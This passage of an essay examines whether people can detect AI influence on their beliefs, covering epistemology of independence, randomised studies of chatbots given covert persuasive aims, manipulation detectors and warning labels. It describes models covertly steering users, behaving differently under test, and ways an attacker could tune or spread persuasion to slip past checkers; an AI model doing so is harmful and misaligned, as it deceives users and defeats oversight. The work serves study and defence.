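The demand for independence does not require a person to give up every opinion that an AI might have influenced, and *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) explains why. Vavova calls an influence irrelevant if it affects a belief without bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by their meaning alone and statements that depend on facts about the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might hold his view because of where he had studied.

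Everyone has beliefs that depend on accidents of this kind, so they can't all be irrational. Vavova asks what makes some of them a cause for concern. In one of her cases, a woman in an experiment watches a short video, reads data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and goes to buy her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to tell her that half the videos contained subliminal messages that made people misread the data, but they won't say whether hers was one of them.

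The woman should now be less confident in pet therapy. She can't answer that the data were convincing and that she must therefore have seen the harmless video. The experimenter also knows that, in principle, somebody might have manipulated her own reading of the data. But she has no particular reason to think so, and she may go on believing what she believed. (Real subliminal messages are far weaker than the ones in this story.)

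Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, but not merely because they lack independent reason to think they are right. Requiring them to revise every belief that lacks such support would lead to scepticism about everything, since nobody can show that all of their thinking is reliable without relying on some of it.

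Experiments can give people good independent reasons to be less sure of an opinion. In the 2023 writing study, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. So out of every 100 people who used that assistant, about ten of the 45 who called social media good would presumably have answered differently without it. One of those 45 who learns the results has about a 22% chance of being among the ten, and should be somewhat less sure of her opinion. (The chance is higher if the assistant also pushed some people the other way, because ten is only the net change.) A person using an assistant that nobody has found to be slanted has no comparable figure. Knowing that some assistants are slanted gives her a reason for a little caution, but not for giving up her opinion.

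People who learn about an influence cannot always correct for it. If the researchers told a participant that her assistant had been slanted but not in which direction, she would have reason to be less confident but would not know which way to adjust. Vavova therefore asks people to revise only as far as they can.

Influence can also improve a person's judgement. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate themselves. Somebody who discovers that an assistant changed her mind therefore needs some reason to think the change was for the worse before she changes it back.

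Elga thinks that whether a student should doubt his view depends on how the influence worked, and he tells Cohen's story in two versions. In the first, both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students go too easy on arguments from their own professors. A student who learns this has reason to think he has broken his own standards, so he should become more cautious. In the second, the universities teach different standards and students apply them perfectly. Elga argues that a student who learns this has no special reason for doubt, because it only reminds him that anyone's standards could be wrong. Vavova puts more weight on the fact that Cohen had considered the two universities equally good guides to philosophical truth. Since at least one of them was leading its students astray, he had independent reason to think it could be his.

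An assistant could influence people in either way. If it led a user to accept a weak argument, she could find the weakness by applying her own standards more carefully, but if it changed the standards themselves, she would find nothing wrong however carefully she applied them. On Elga's view, she could reasonably keep her new standards even after learning where they came from, as long as they fitted together. That is hard to accept if they came from a product whose operator profits from them. Vavova's approach seems better here, because the operator's motive could be an independent reason to think that the new standards are worse than the old.

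Evidence of influence may also be too weak to justify changing a belief but strong enough to justify a check. Suppose a manager used one of her company's 30 AI assistants to compare two suppliers. She then reads that one of the 30 has been giving slanted comparisons, and can't remember which she used. If all are equally likely, there is about a 3% chance that she used the faulty one. That is too small a chance to justify canceling her contract with the supplier she chose, but she can check the log in a minute to see which assistant she used. If the log is gone, she can find out more about the suppliers, or show the original documents to a colleague who used no assistant and see whether he reaches the same conclusion.

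How much effort she should make depends on how difficult the check is and how serious a mistake would be. If she is buying a box of printer paper, she might reasonably not check at all.

### From one opinion to everything

The manager can investigate because the influence is local, casting doubt on her view of the suppliers but not on her ability to read a log. Elga similarly assumes that hypoxia does not affect the pilot's thinking about what to do if she has it. In his interview with Marshall, Christensen gives the example of a pilot who distrusts a complicated fuel calculation but can still see that she had better stick to her original flight plan. She has not proved that this simpler thought is reliable, but Christensen thinks that people are entitled to trust their own reasoning until they have a special reason to doubt it.

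The more of a person's thinking an influence affects, the less she can rely on to check for it. Christensen imagines a scientist who has taken a drug that distorts reasoning. She might try to rely on her memory of what she thought beforehand, so he supposes that the drug also distorts memories of earlier opinions. AI may already do something like this on a small scale, since the assistant in the 2023 writing study seems to have changed how some people remembered their earlier opinions.

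A person with a faulty memory could check a written record of her earlier views, provided she still trusted it and read it fairly. She could also ask friends who knew those views. But an assistant might have undermined these checks too, by making her distrust those friends, as in the story of the politician and her adviser, or by being the only thing that ever searched her old notes.

The outside test would gradually lose its value in the same way. Suppose the influence also reached the people who design the test or interpret its results, so that more and more influenced people passed. If 90% of uninfluenced people still passed, and the chance that a person was influenced was 10% before the test, the results would be as follows.

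| Influenced people who pass | Chance that someone who passes is influenced |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 6.9% |
| 80% | 9.0% |
| 90% | 10.0% |

In the last row, passing the test makes no difference, and the same would be true of every test under global influence. A person would have to interpret each result with the judgement that was in question, and an influence that reached everything could make the result look fine. Further checks would not help, because each would look the same whether or not the influence existed. Nobody can therefore rule out global influence using only their own judgement, but being unable to rule it out does not make it more likely.

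Vavova makes a similar point by imagining that everything Cohen believes rests on the philosophical distinction he learned at Oxford. To assess his belief in the distinction independently, he would have to set aside all his other beliefs, which would leave him nothing to assess it with. Her principle gives him no guidance in this case. She thinks this is right, because something counts as evidence only against a background of other beliefs.

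Christensen told Marshall that he was just as stuck. He said "It beats me" about what a person should believe after getting excellent evidence that she has taken a drug that distorts beliefs about everything, including how to avoid its effects.

A person who concluded that she should doubt everything would be relying on her own reasoning, which is among the things in doubt. Some philosophers infer that no evidence could undermine all of a person's beliefs at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doubts can cover more or fewer beliefs, so even if doubt about all of them is impossible, it is unclear what to say about doubt that covers nearly all of them. Christensen also considers this range of cases one of the hardest obstacles to stating an independence requirement.

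The more realistic worries about AI fall in this range. Years with an assistant might affect a person's opinions on many subjects, her memory of earlier opinions and her choice of experts, without affecting her ability to count or read a date. Philosophers don't agree on how much she should then doubt herself. The table suggests that she should still use whatever checks remain, since passing even a test that 60% of influenced people pass would gain her more than the 0.3 points she got from introspection.

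### Is this just Descartes' deceiver again?

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes imagined a deceiver powerful and cunning enough to make him wrong about the whole outside world and even simple arithmetic. He decided he could at least be sure of his own existence, since the deceiver needed somebody to deceive. To recover his other beliefs, he argued that a good God would not let him go wrong about things he perceived clearly. Critics have long objected that this argument itself relied on his clear perceptions. If they are right, he made much the same mistake as the drugged volunteer who uses his own answer to show that he is immune.

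The worry that AI could influence people undetectably adds little to Descartes's skepticism unless there is some evidence for it. Vavova illustrates the difference with two versions of a conversation. In one, a friend remarks that they might both be brains in vats, fed with false experiences, but gives no reason to believe it. In the other, the friend confesses to having flipped a coin the day before to decide whether to put the listener's brain in a vat, which makes it about 50% likely that the listener is a brain in a vat.

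The experiments are evidence of local influence, much as the confession is, though the chance of influence is usually smaller. Nobody has ever had comparable evidence of Descartes' deceiver.

The experiments provide much less support for global influence. They do make it less far-fetched than the deceiver, because AI systems exist, many people use them, and some have changed people's minds. But changing people's opinions on a single topic requires much less than controlling every belief and method they could use to check it. Global influence would also have to last, and the persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study mostly faded within months. Finally, any influence that researchers have demonstrated is necessarily one that somebody could detect.

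Suppose someone puts the chance of global AI influence at one in a million, and thinks the experimental results would be ten times as likely if it existed. She should then raise the chance to about one in 100,000, which is still remote. The results may not even count in favour of global influence, because an AI that controlled what everybody believed might stop researchers from finding or publishing them.

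People checking for AI influence also have more to work with than Descartes had. Chatbots are recent, so no chatbot could have shaped older printed books and handwritten diaries, and some people still rarely or never use AI. An influence that reached even these sources would be much like Descartes's deceiver, but one that did not reach all of them would leave somebody with independent grounds for noticing it. Even the coin-flip story depends on such grounds, because the listener can take the confession seriously only if she still trusts her understanding of what a coin flip means.

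### Proof, knowledge and reasonable confidence

A person cannot prove that no AI is influencing her if proof must exclude every possibility, including an influence on her ability to recognise a proof. By that standard, she also cannot prove that she is not a brain in a vat, so the limitation is not specific to AI.

People may be able to know something without being able to prove it. Step 4 of the argument about safeguards assumes that people cannot know a safeguard works unless they can rule out influence on their own judgement. Some philosophers would disagree. Ernest Sosa, whose view Christensen describes, distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. A person has animal knowledge when she forms beliefs using reliable faculties such as perception. Reflective knowledge also involves considering how reliable she is. If Sosa is right, an engineer whose judgement is in fact reliable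 could have animal knowledge that a safeguard works, even if she could not show that her judgement was reliable.

She could also lose this knowledge without ever having been influenced. Christensen told Marshall that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose the engineer learns that most of her colleagues have become worse at spotting faults since they started using an assistant that she also uses. Even if the assistant has had no effect on her, until she has checked, she has good reason to doubt her approval of the safeguard, and on Christensen's view she no longer knows that it works.

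For most practical purposes, people need a reasonable degree of confidence. Someone who passes the outside test in the first example can be about 97.6% confident that the assistant has not influenced her on the question tested. That is plenty for a post about social media, but a 2.4% chance of compromised judgement may be too high for an engineer approving a safeguard on which many lives depend. A second test with the same pass rates would lower that chance to about 0.5% if the two tests tended to miss different people, but passing it would add almost nothing if they missed the same people.

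Even then, she would be confident only about her judgement of that safeguard. She would not have shown that all her thinking was free of AI influence. Christensen does not think people can reasonably be asked to justify the reliability of all their thinking without relying on any of it, but he does think they have to respect strong evidence that they are unreliable. If a test suggests that an assistant has impaired the engineer's judgement, she cannot dismiss the result just because her reasons for approving the safeguard still seem good to her.

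## Can anyone else detect influence that the person cannot?

Other people can test the engineer's judgement without asking her how it feels. The most dependable way is to randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant, then compare the two groups' average answers. Random assignment spreads earlier opinions, moods and gullibility roughly evenly between the groups. If the groups are large and their answers clearly differ, the assistant is almost certainly the reason.

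Averaging across many people can reveal influence that no participant notices. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and an assistant raises everybody's rating by 5. A woman who moves from 55 to 60 has no reason to suspect the assistant, since her rating might drift that far in a week anyway. Across several hundred people, such drifts mostly cancel out, leaving the 5-point increase visible in the average.

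The number of people needed depends on the effect size $d$, which here is 5/25 = 0.2. With $n$ people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark (80% power), the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. So

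$$d = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

Detecting an effect of 0.2, about what Jakesch and colleagues found for opinions of social media, takes 392 people in each group. Halving the effect to 0.1 quadruples that number to 1,568. Researchers need only about half as many participants if they also ask for opinions beforehand and adjust for them, provided the earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.7.

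Researchers who don't know which way an assistant leans can ask about many opinions at once, and this requires fewer extra people than one might expect. Testing 100 opinions at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms, so they would need a threshold 100 times stricter for each opinion. For an effect of 0.2, that raises the number of people per group from 392 to about 930. They would still miss a shift in any opinion they didn't think to include.

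### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported nine studies of this kind, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants gave an opinion, learned more about the topic, and gave their opinion again. Chance put each of them into one of three groups:

- **Explicit steering.** Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal, such as getting the person to oppose a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
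- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions ruled out deception and invented facts.
- **Flip cards.** People read short arguments on cards and talked to no AI.

The table covers people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards. It gives the share who ended up on the side the AI or the cards favoured.

| Subject | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio, non-explicit | Odds ratio, explicit |
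|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, the odds of switching sides were 327 to 175 with explicit steering and 153 to 282 with the cards. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the AI moved people no more than the cards did. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

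The cards were one-sided too, so these ratios compare the AI with other slanted material and understate its total influence. This matters most for health, where the cards alone moved almost half the people, so a ratio of 0.79 doesn't show that the health chatbot had no influence. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have appealed to people more because they looked like customer reviews.

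The AI also affected what people did. In finance, 60% to 62% of people who had talked to the AI staked bonus money on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. About 40% agreed to sign a petition on the policy they had discussed, compared with 34%. Donations to a political cause rose too little to rule out chance, and in health the AI made no clear difference to what people did.

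The researchers did not directly test whether participants noticed the steering, but they asked whether the chatbot had been balanced and objective. In the policy studies, the average answer was 3.7 out of 5 with non-explicit steering and 3.5 with explicit steering. On average, people leaned toward calling a chatbot balanced when it had been instructed to take a side, but the comparison still revealed the shift.

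Akbulut and colleagues also used an AI judge to count eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and social pressure. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% without, yet explicit steering did not change significantly more minds. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, perhaps because the model used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. Blaming another group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more belief change.

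The researchers conclude that propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, does not consistently predict efficacy, how much people change. A company that only searched transcripts for known tactics could approve a model that seldom uses them but changes people as much as one that uses them often. The company also can't assume that a result from one country holds in another, because participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

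### Where the comparison fails

A comparison needs people the AI has not influenced. If nearly everyone uses similar assistants, researchers can still ask a random half of participants to stop for a month, but that measures only the effect of stopping. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people kept making an AI's error after its advice had ended, and an influence that lasts like this would remain in both groups. Comparing one assistant with another would reveal a slant peculiar to one but miss any slant they share.

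Influence can also spread from users to non-users. Suppose an assistant shifts its users' opinions by 0.2 standard deviations, and they pass on half of that shift to colleagues who don't use it. The measured difference between the two groups shrinks to 0.1, so researchers need four times as many people to detect it, even though the assistant has influenced everyone. They could assign whole workplaces to use the assistant or not, but colleagues tend to think alike, so each extra person from the same workplace adds less information. With 100 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.02 between colleagues' opinions, the study needs about three times as many participants as one that assigns individuals.

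Tests can also miss slow change. If an assistant moved its users by 0.01 standard deviations a week, a weekly test would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it. If the shifts added up, they would reach 0.52 standard deviations after a year, and 58 people per group would be enough. But researchers would have to keep people in their groups for the whole year, and the developer might replace the model before then. The shifts also may not add up, because the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded.

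An average can hide influence on a few people. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that behaved badly only with the 2% of simulated users who responded well to it. If a real assistant moved 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and left the rest alone, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it would take 39,200 people per group. An assistant that pushed half its users to the left and half to the right could produce no average effect, even though their opinions would move further apart.

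Finally, a model may behave differently when tested. With explicit steering, the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with simulated ones. The researchers think this was because simulated people talk differently, but they could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person was at risk. Either way, a model's behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. A model that could recognise a test might also behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced emissions when their software detected an inspection.

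Developers could avoid several of these problems by randomly giving half of their users one version of an assistant and the other half a different version. This would test the assistant in normal use, and with millions of users it could detect very small effects. However, outsiders would depend on the developer to run the comparison and publish the result, and users would have to consent to questions about their opinions.

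### Could an equally capable AI recognise manipulation?

A group comparison doesn't help someone who is about to read a particular message. Another AI could check the message first, but Paul Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about how well this would work against a capable manipulator.

Christiano claims that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing it. A manipulator sends a message because it predicts that the target will react in a particular way, for reasons she would not endorse. A defender of similar ability can make the same prediction and can therefore justify blocking the message or adding a warning. Christiano thought this was clearest when the attacker writes many messages and sends the one it expects to work best.

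He also gave a simple model in which $J^*$ is the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation, $J$ is the judgement she actually reaches, and $\hat{J}$ is her AI assistant's estimate of $J^*$. An attacker sends a message that distorts $J$, hoping to distort $\hat{J}$ as well. If the assistant knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot predict which way $\hat{J}$ will move, because the assistant can foresee and allow for any push that the attacker can foresee. For example, suppose both know that a message adds 10 points to people's opinion of a policy whatever the policy's merits. If the person's opinion rises from 60 to 70 after she reads it, the assistant should attribute the rise to the message.

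This protects an assistant that acts on the person's behalf, but the person herself still thinks 70. To protect her, the assistant would have to keep the message from her or explain the error. Christiano thought explaining was the ideal response when the attack relied on a false claim.

The case of the attacker with many drafts can be worked out in numbers. Suppose an attacker writes four natural-sounding drafts of each message, scores them for how strongly they favour some conclusion, and sends the highest. Scores of ordinary messages follow a bell curve. The best of four is then on average 1.03 standard deviations above normal. One such message proves nothing, because about 15% of honest messages score at least that high. But the average of ten honest messages has a standard error of only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. A defender that scores messages in the same way, and knows what is normal,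 will see a deviation of

$$\frac{1.03}{1/\sqrt{10}} \approx 3.3 \text{ standard errors.}$$

An honest sender would produce a run like that about once in 1,800 times.

An attacker can achieve more before anyone can detect it by applying weaker pressure over more messages, provided the effects add up. If it writes only two drafts of each message and sends the more persuasive one, that draft is on average 0.56 standard deviations above normal, and the deviation takes about 33 messages to become as conspicuous as in the first case. By then the attacker has sent a total of about 19 standard deviations of extra persuasion, compared with about 10 in the first case.

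Christiano did not expect filters to provide most of the protection. He imagined that strangers would have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability before he read their messages, so that a manipulator would lose something even if its target discovered the trick late or only occasionally. He compared the problem to computer security and thought it was not especially hard in principle, though civilisation might still fail to cope with it.

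His argument assumes that the attacker predicts the effect of its message. The slanted writing assistant and the flattering chatbot can influence people without predicting the effect, so a defender may have no prediction to match. Accidental influence could then be harder to recognise than to produce.

### Dai's objections

Dai asked Christiano to imagine an attacker that tells its AI to talk to him, perhaps for years, until he adopts some religion or moral theory and spreads it to his friends. The AI would imitate ordinary human conversation about what is right. Its argument might contain a philosophical error that neither Christiano nor his assistant could find. Nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy, and they would need to know this to tell such an argument from a good one.

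The defender in the worked example knew how persuasive honest messages are, but on a moral question, ten unusually convincing messages that push the same way might come from a manipulator that hid its weaker drafts or from a friend who is right and has good arguments. Christiano acknowledged that a defender could tell which of two messages pushed harder toward a conclusion without being able to tell whether sound reasoning would push that way too. He thought this could happen only when the answer depended on something that other people knew and the defender did not, or when the assistant had to defer to a discussion among many people.

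Dai then considered a filter that judges the sender. Christiano's assistant would model what Dai would naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that an AI had manipulated him. But if Dai reached a surprising conclusion by honest thought, his own assistant might warn him that mentioning it would look suspicious to Christiano's assistant and could get him blocked. The ideas that spread would then depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people had thought through. A bad filter could also be hard to replace, since anyone who proposed a better one might look like an attacker.

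Christiano replied that he would rather judge messages by their effects than work out whether the sender was compromised, though he agreed that the two approaches would look much alike in Dai's case. He also thought he and Dai had different situations in mind. He was picturing a short, dangerous period in which people put off the hardest moral questions and could tell their assistants not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. His main worry was that people would keep arguing on the internet anyway.

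Dai's objection is strong where there is no agreed way to check an answer, but many of the decisions that matter for safeguards can be checked. People can test whether a supplier is cheaper, or whether a protection stops a known attack, without resolving philosophical questions. Other decisions, such as how much risk is acceptable or which kinds of persuasion should count as manipulation, are closer to Dai's case.

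### How well AI detects influence so far

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models can detect when a conversation has changed someone's mind. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In most conversations the model had a hidden aim, which was sometimes harmful, such as promoting risky investments, and sometimes meant to benefit the user. The researchers call their framework and the resulting dialogues PUPPET.

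They first tried four existing methods for spotting manipulation in text. Eight of the nine scores these methods produced had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the AI had been, had a correlation of only 0.14. The methods may still detect manipulative language, as designed, but like Google DeepMind's count of tactics, they reveal little about the effect on the person.

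Shen and colleagues then gave four models each transcript and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, far higher than with the older methods. But the predictions were poor for individuals, with a typical error (root mean square) of 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so always guessing the average change would have been about as accurate as the worst model. Adding details of people's background and personality did not consistently improve the predictions.

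The models could be more useful for estimating averages, because individual errors cancel out over many conversations. But adding conversations would not remove a consistent error, such as Llama 3.1's average overestimate of the change by 2.8 points when it had no personal details. None of the four models is current, and newer ones may predict better.

These results do not refute Christiano, who claimed only that a defender could match an equally capable attacker. GPT-4o probably could not judge its own effect any better than the other models could. The results do show what happens if the attacker knows more. Suppose an attacker could see exactly how persuasive each of its four drafts was, while the defender's scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the truth. After ten messages, the defender would see a deviation of about 1.5 standard errors, compared with 3.3 for a defender that knew as much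 as the attacker. The less informed defender would need about 47 messages to be as sure.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether timely information could protect people. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 488 participants sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden aim. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the agent's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled each reply that used a manipulative tactic. If they clicked, it highlighted the phrase, explained how it might be influencing them, and named the hidden aim behind it.

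People without the interface moved 15.3 points toward the agent's aim, and people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The effect size was 0.50. The researchers had planned for 0.35, which would have required about 130 people per group.

This worked much better than the warnings in the autocomplete experiments, perhaps because DISARM showed people which way the agent was pushing and put its labels next to the relevant replies, as Williams-Ceci had suggested for autocomplete. But people who have just read that a chatbot is trying to persuade them of something may be reluctant to admit that they now believe it, so part of the difference could be in what they reported rather than what they believed. Every labelled reply came from an agent that really was manipulating people, so the experiment does not show whether mistaken labels would turn people against honest advice.

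A more serious limitation is that DISARM did not detect anything. Before each reply, the agent wrote down the tactic and hidden aim it would use, and the interface read this plan, which no real manipulator would hand over. Smith and colleagues had first tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with two human readers was between 0.01 and 0.11. The readers' agreement with each other was only between 0.35 and 0.49. So the experiment shows that accurate information about an influence can protect people, but not how to obtain that information.

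In another experiment, a checker that had to work from the text was somewhat more successful. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, ran a separate model alongside a chatbot and had an animated dog alert people to flattery, brand promotion and three other kinds of manipulation. Of the 150 participants, 80% flagged no manipulative replies themselves. Yet simple warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced the rate at which people followed the chatbot's steering from 71.7% to 53.7%. These people did not become significantly better at spotting manipulation themselves, so the protection seems to have come from the checker.

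Each group in that experiment had only about 30 people, and three other versions of the dog had no significant effect, including one that gave the same timely warnings but also made people write a response. The researchers had also planned the manipulation around the five kinds that the checker looked for. That may be why the checker did better than Smith and colleagues' classifier, which had to choose among 17 tactics.

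### Checkers with the same blind spots

An AI checker has some advantages over a human one. It can review each conversation without having spent months getting used to the assistant. People can also copy it and test it thousands of times, for instance by planting a known slant in some conversations and counting how many it catches. But the owner of a manipulative AI may be able to test the checker too. Someone with a copy of it can try drafts until one gets past it, and the kinds of influence it doesn't measure will be the easiest to use.

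A checker may also miss the same things as the model it checks. Two models from one company may share much of their training data and have learned from the same raters. If the raters liked a certain kind of flattery, the model being checked will tend to produce it and the checker will tend to approve of it. Sharma and colleagues faced this risk when they used one Claude model to classify conversations with other Claude models.

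The PUPPET dialogues offer a small test of whether a model overlooks its own influence, because GPT-4o was both the persuader and one of the four models that predicted its effect. GPT-4o underestimated how far people's views had moved by 1.3 to 1.6 points, while Gemini and Llama overestimated it. This would be expected if GPT-4o overlooked its own influence. If it did, the effect was slight. The error was small, DeepSeek's model also underestimated the shift in one version of the test, and GPT-4o's predictions had the highest correlation with the actual shifts.

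Using a model from another developer reduces the risk but does not remove it, because different developers' models learn from much of the same text and from people with similar tastes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a freely downloadable model for their checker so that someone other than the chatbot's developer could run it, eventually on the user's own computer. This makes the checker more independent of the company, which is useful even if the two models share some tendencies.

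The most awkward shared flaw may come from people, because developers often train or grade a checker by asking people which messages are manipulative. If people don't notice a kind of influence, they won't mark it, and the checker will learn to ignore it too. People also find it hard to agree on the kinds they do notice. The AI judge at Google DeepMind was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. When Akbulut and colleagues asked experts to review a few of the difficult cases, the experts agreed with the AI judge only slightly more than chance would produce, and they didn't agree with laypeople at all.

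Randomised experiments could supply a better standard. Researchers could show each message to some people and not to others, measure how much it changed readers' views, and train a checker on the results. The checker could learn to recognise influences that neither its makers nor the readers had noticed. It would have the same limits as the experiments, so if they lasted 15 minutes, it would learn little about influence that builds up over a year. It would also flag both good and bad arguments, since both change people's minds, and somebody would still have to decide which changes were for the worse.

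## Which safeguards depend on people noticing the influence, and which do not?

A simple way to sort safeguards is to ask whether each would still work if the target noticed nothing. Many of the cheapest and most popular ones would not. A label on a chatbot, for example, protects a user only if she reads it and then treats the chatbot's answers differently, whereas a rule that stops the operator from taking money for recommendations protects her even if she has never heard of it.

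### AI labels

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether knowing this changes how much a chatbot persuades people. They had 1,500 British adults talk briefly to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, all of which people in an earlier study had been fairly easily persuaded to support. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group that saw no label, and by 13.1 points in a group that saw the EU's label for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner throughout it.

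People had not overlooked the label, since 97.8% of them correctly remembered it. But at least 98% of people in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label thought they remembered one. For most people the label contained no news. (The experiment leaves open whether labels help in social media feeds, where readers may not know who or what wrote a post.)

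Labels that tell people something they didn't know have not reduced persuasion either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read messages about public policy that carried an AI label, a human label or no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

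Some studies appear to disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But people can rate an argument unpersuasive and still move toward its conclusion, so measuring their opinions before and after they read it is a better test.

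Labels also have side effects. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes research in which "AI-generated" labels made headlines seem less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. If assistants with known slants carried warnings, people might trust an unlabelled one more than they should.

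### Warnings about aims and bias

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, a third group saw the AI label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would argue for, the method it would use, and the order to hide its aim. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the others. People in this group reported arguing back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

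This disclosure works only if the operator knows the system's aim and is honest about it, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want it to be binding and open to audit. An operator whose assistant had picked up a slant by accident would have no aim to disclose. The drop in persuasion is also not purely a benefit, because the chatbot persuaded by presenting facts and evidence, and people on their guard may have dismissed some good arguments along with the bad.

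DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, give a clearer example of that cost. In a preregistered experiment in December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT (running on GPT-4.1) about an economic claim that the person believed and most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens:

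- a blank screen;
- a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party the person opposed;
- a similar warning with added facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the rejected claim fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the lighter partisan warning and 0.86 after the heavier one. The lighter warning therefore cut persuasion by 23% (95% CI 9% to 35%) and the heavier one by 28% (95% CI 16% to 40%), so most of ChatGPT's influence remained. Among people who had firmly believed the claim, 34.4% completely reversed their view after the blank screen, compared with 22.1% after the heavier warning.

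In the transcripts, people who got the heavier warning wrote more and argued more. This suggests that they kept paying attention to the source, though the researchers had expected that distrust might make them stop.

The researchers told Democrats that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left. The warnings used only true facts, selected differently for each party, and both parties became harder to persuade. The warnings did not depend on ChatGPT being biased about the claim under discussion, and here they made people less likely to accept what most economists think. Someone who wanted to protect a false belief could use the same warning against an honest assistant.

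### Why did warnings work there and not for autocomplete?

Warnings made no detectable difference in the autocomplete experiments, but a modest benefit would have been very hard to detect. Suppose the biased assistant shifted opinions by 0.4 standard deviations, about twice the effect in the 2023 study, and a warning cut this by 28%. The cut would be 0.112 standard deviations, and by the formula for comparing two groups,

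$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{0.112^2} \approx 1{,}250 \text{ people per group.}$$

The whole experiment had 1,097 people. The researchers measured opinions beforehand, which reduces the number required, but probably not by enough. ChatGPT's effect was about twice as large, so the heavier partisan warning changed the outcome by 0.22 standard deviations. Detecting a change of that size takes about 320 people per group, and DiGiuseppe and Robison had more than 500. So the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

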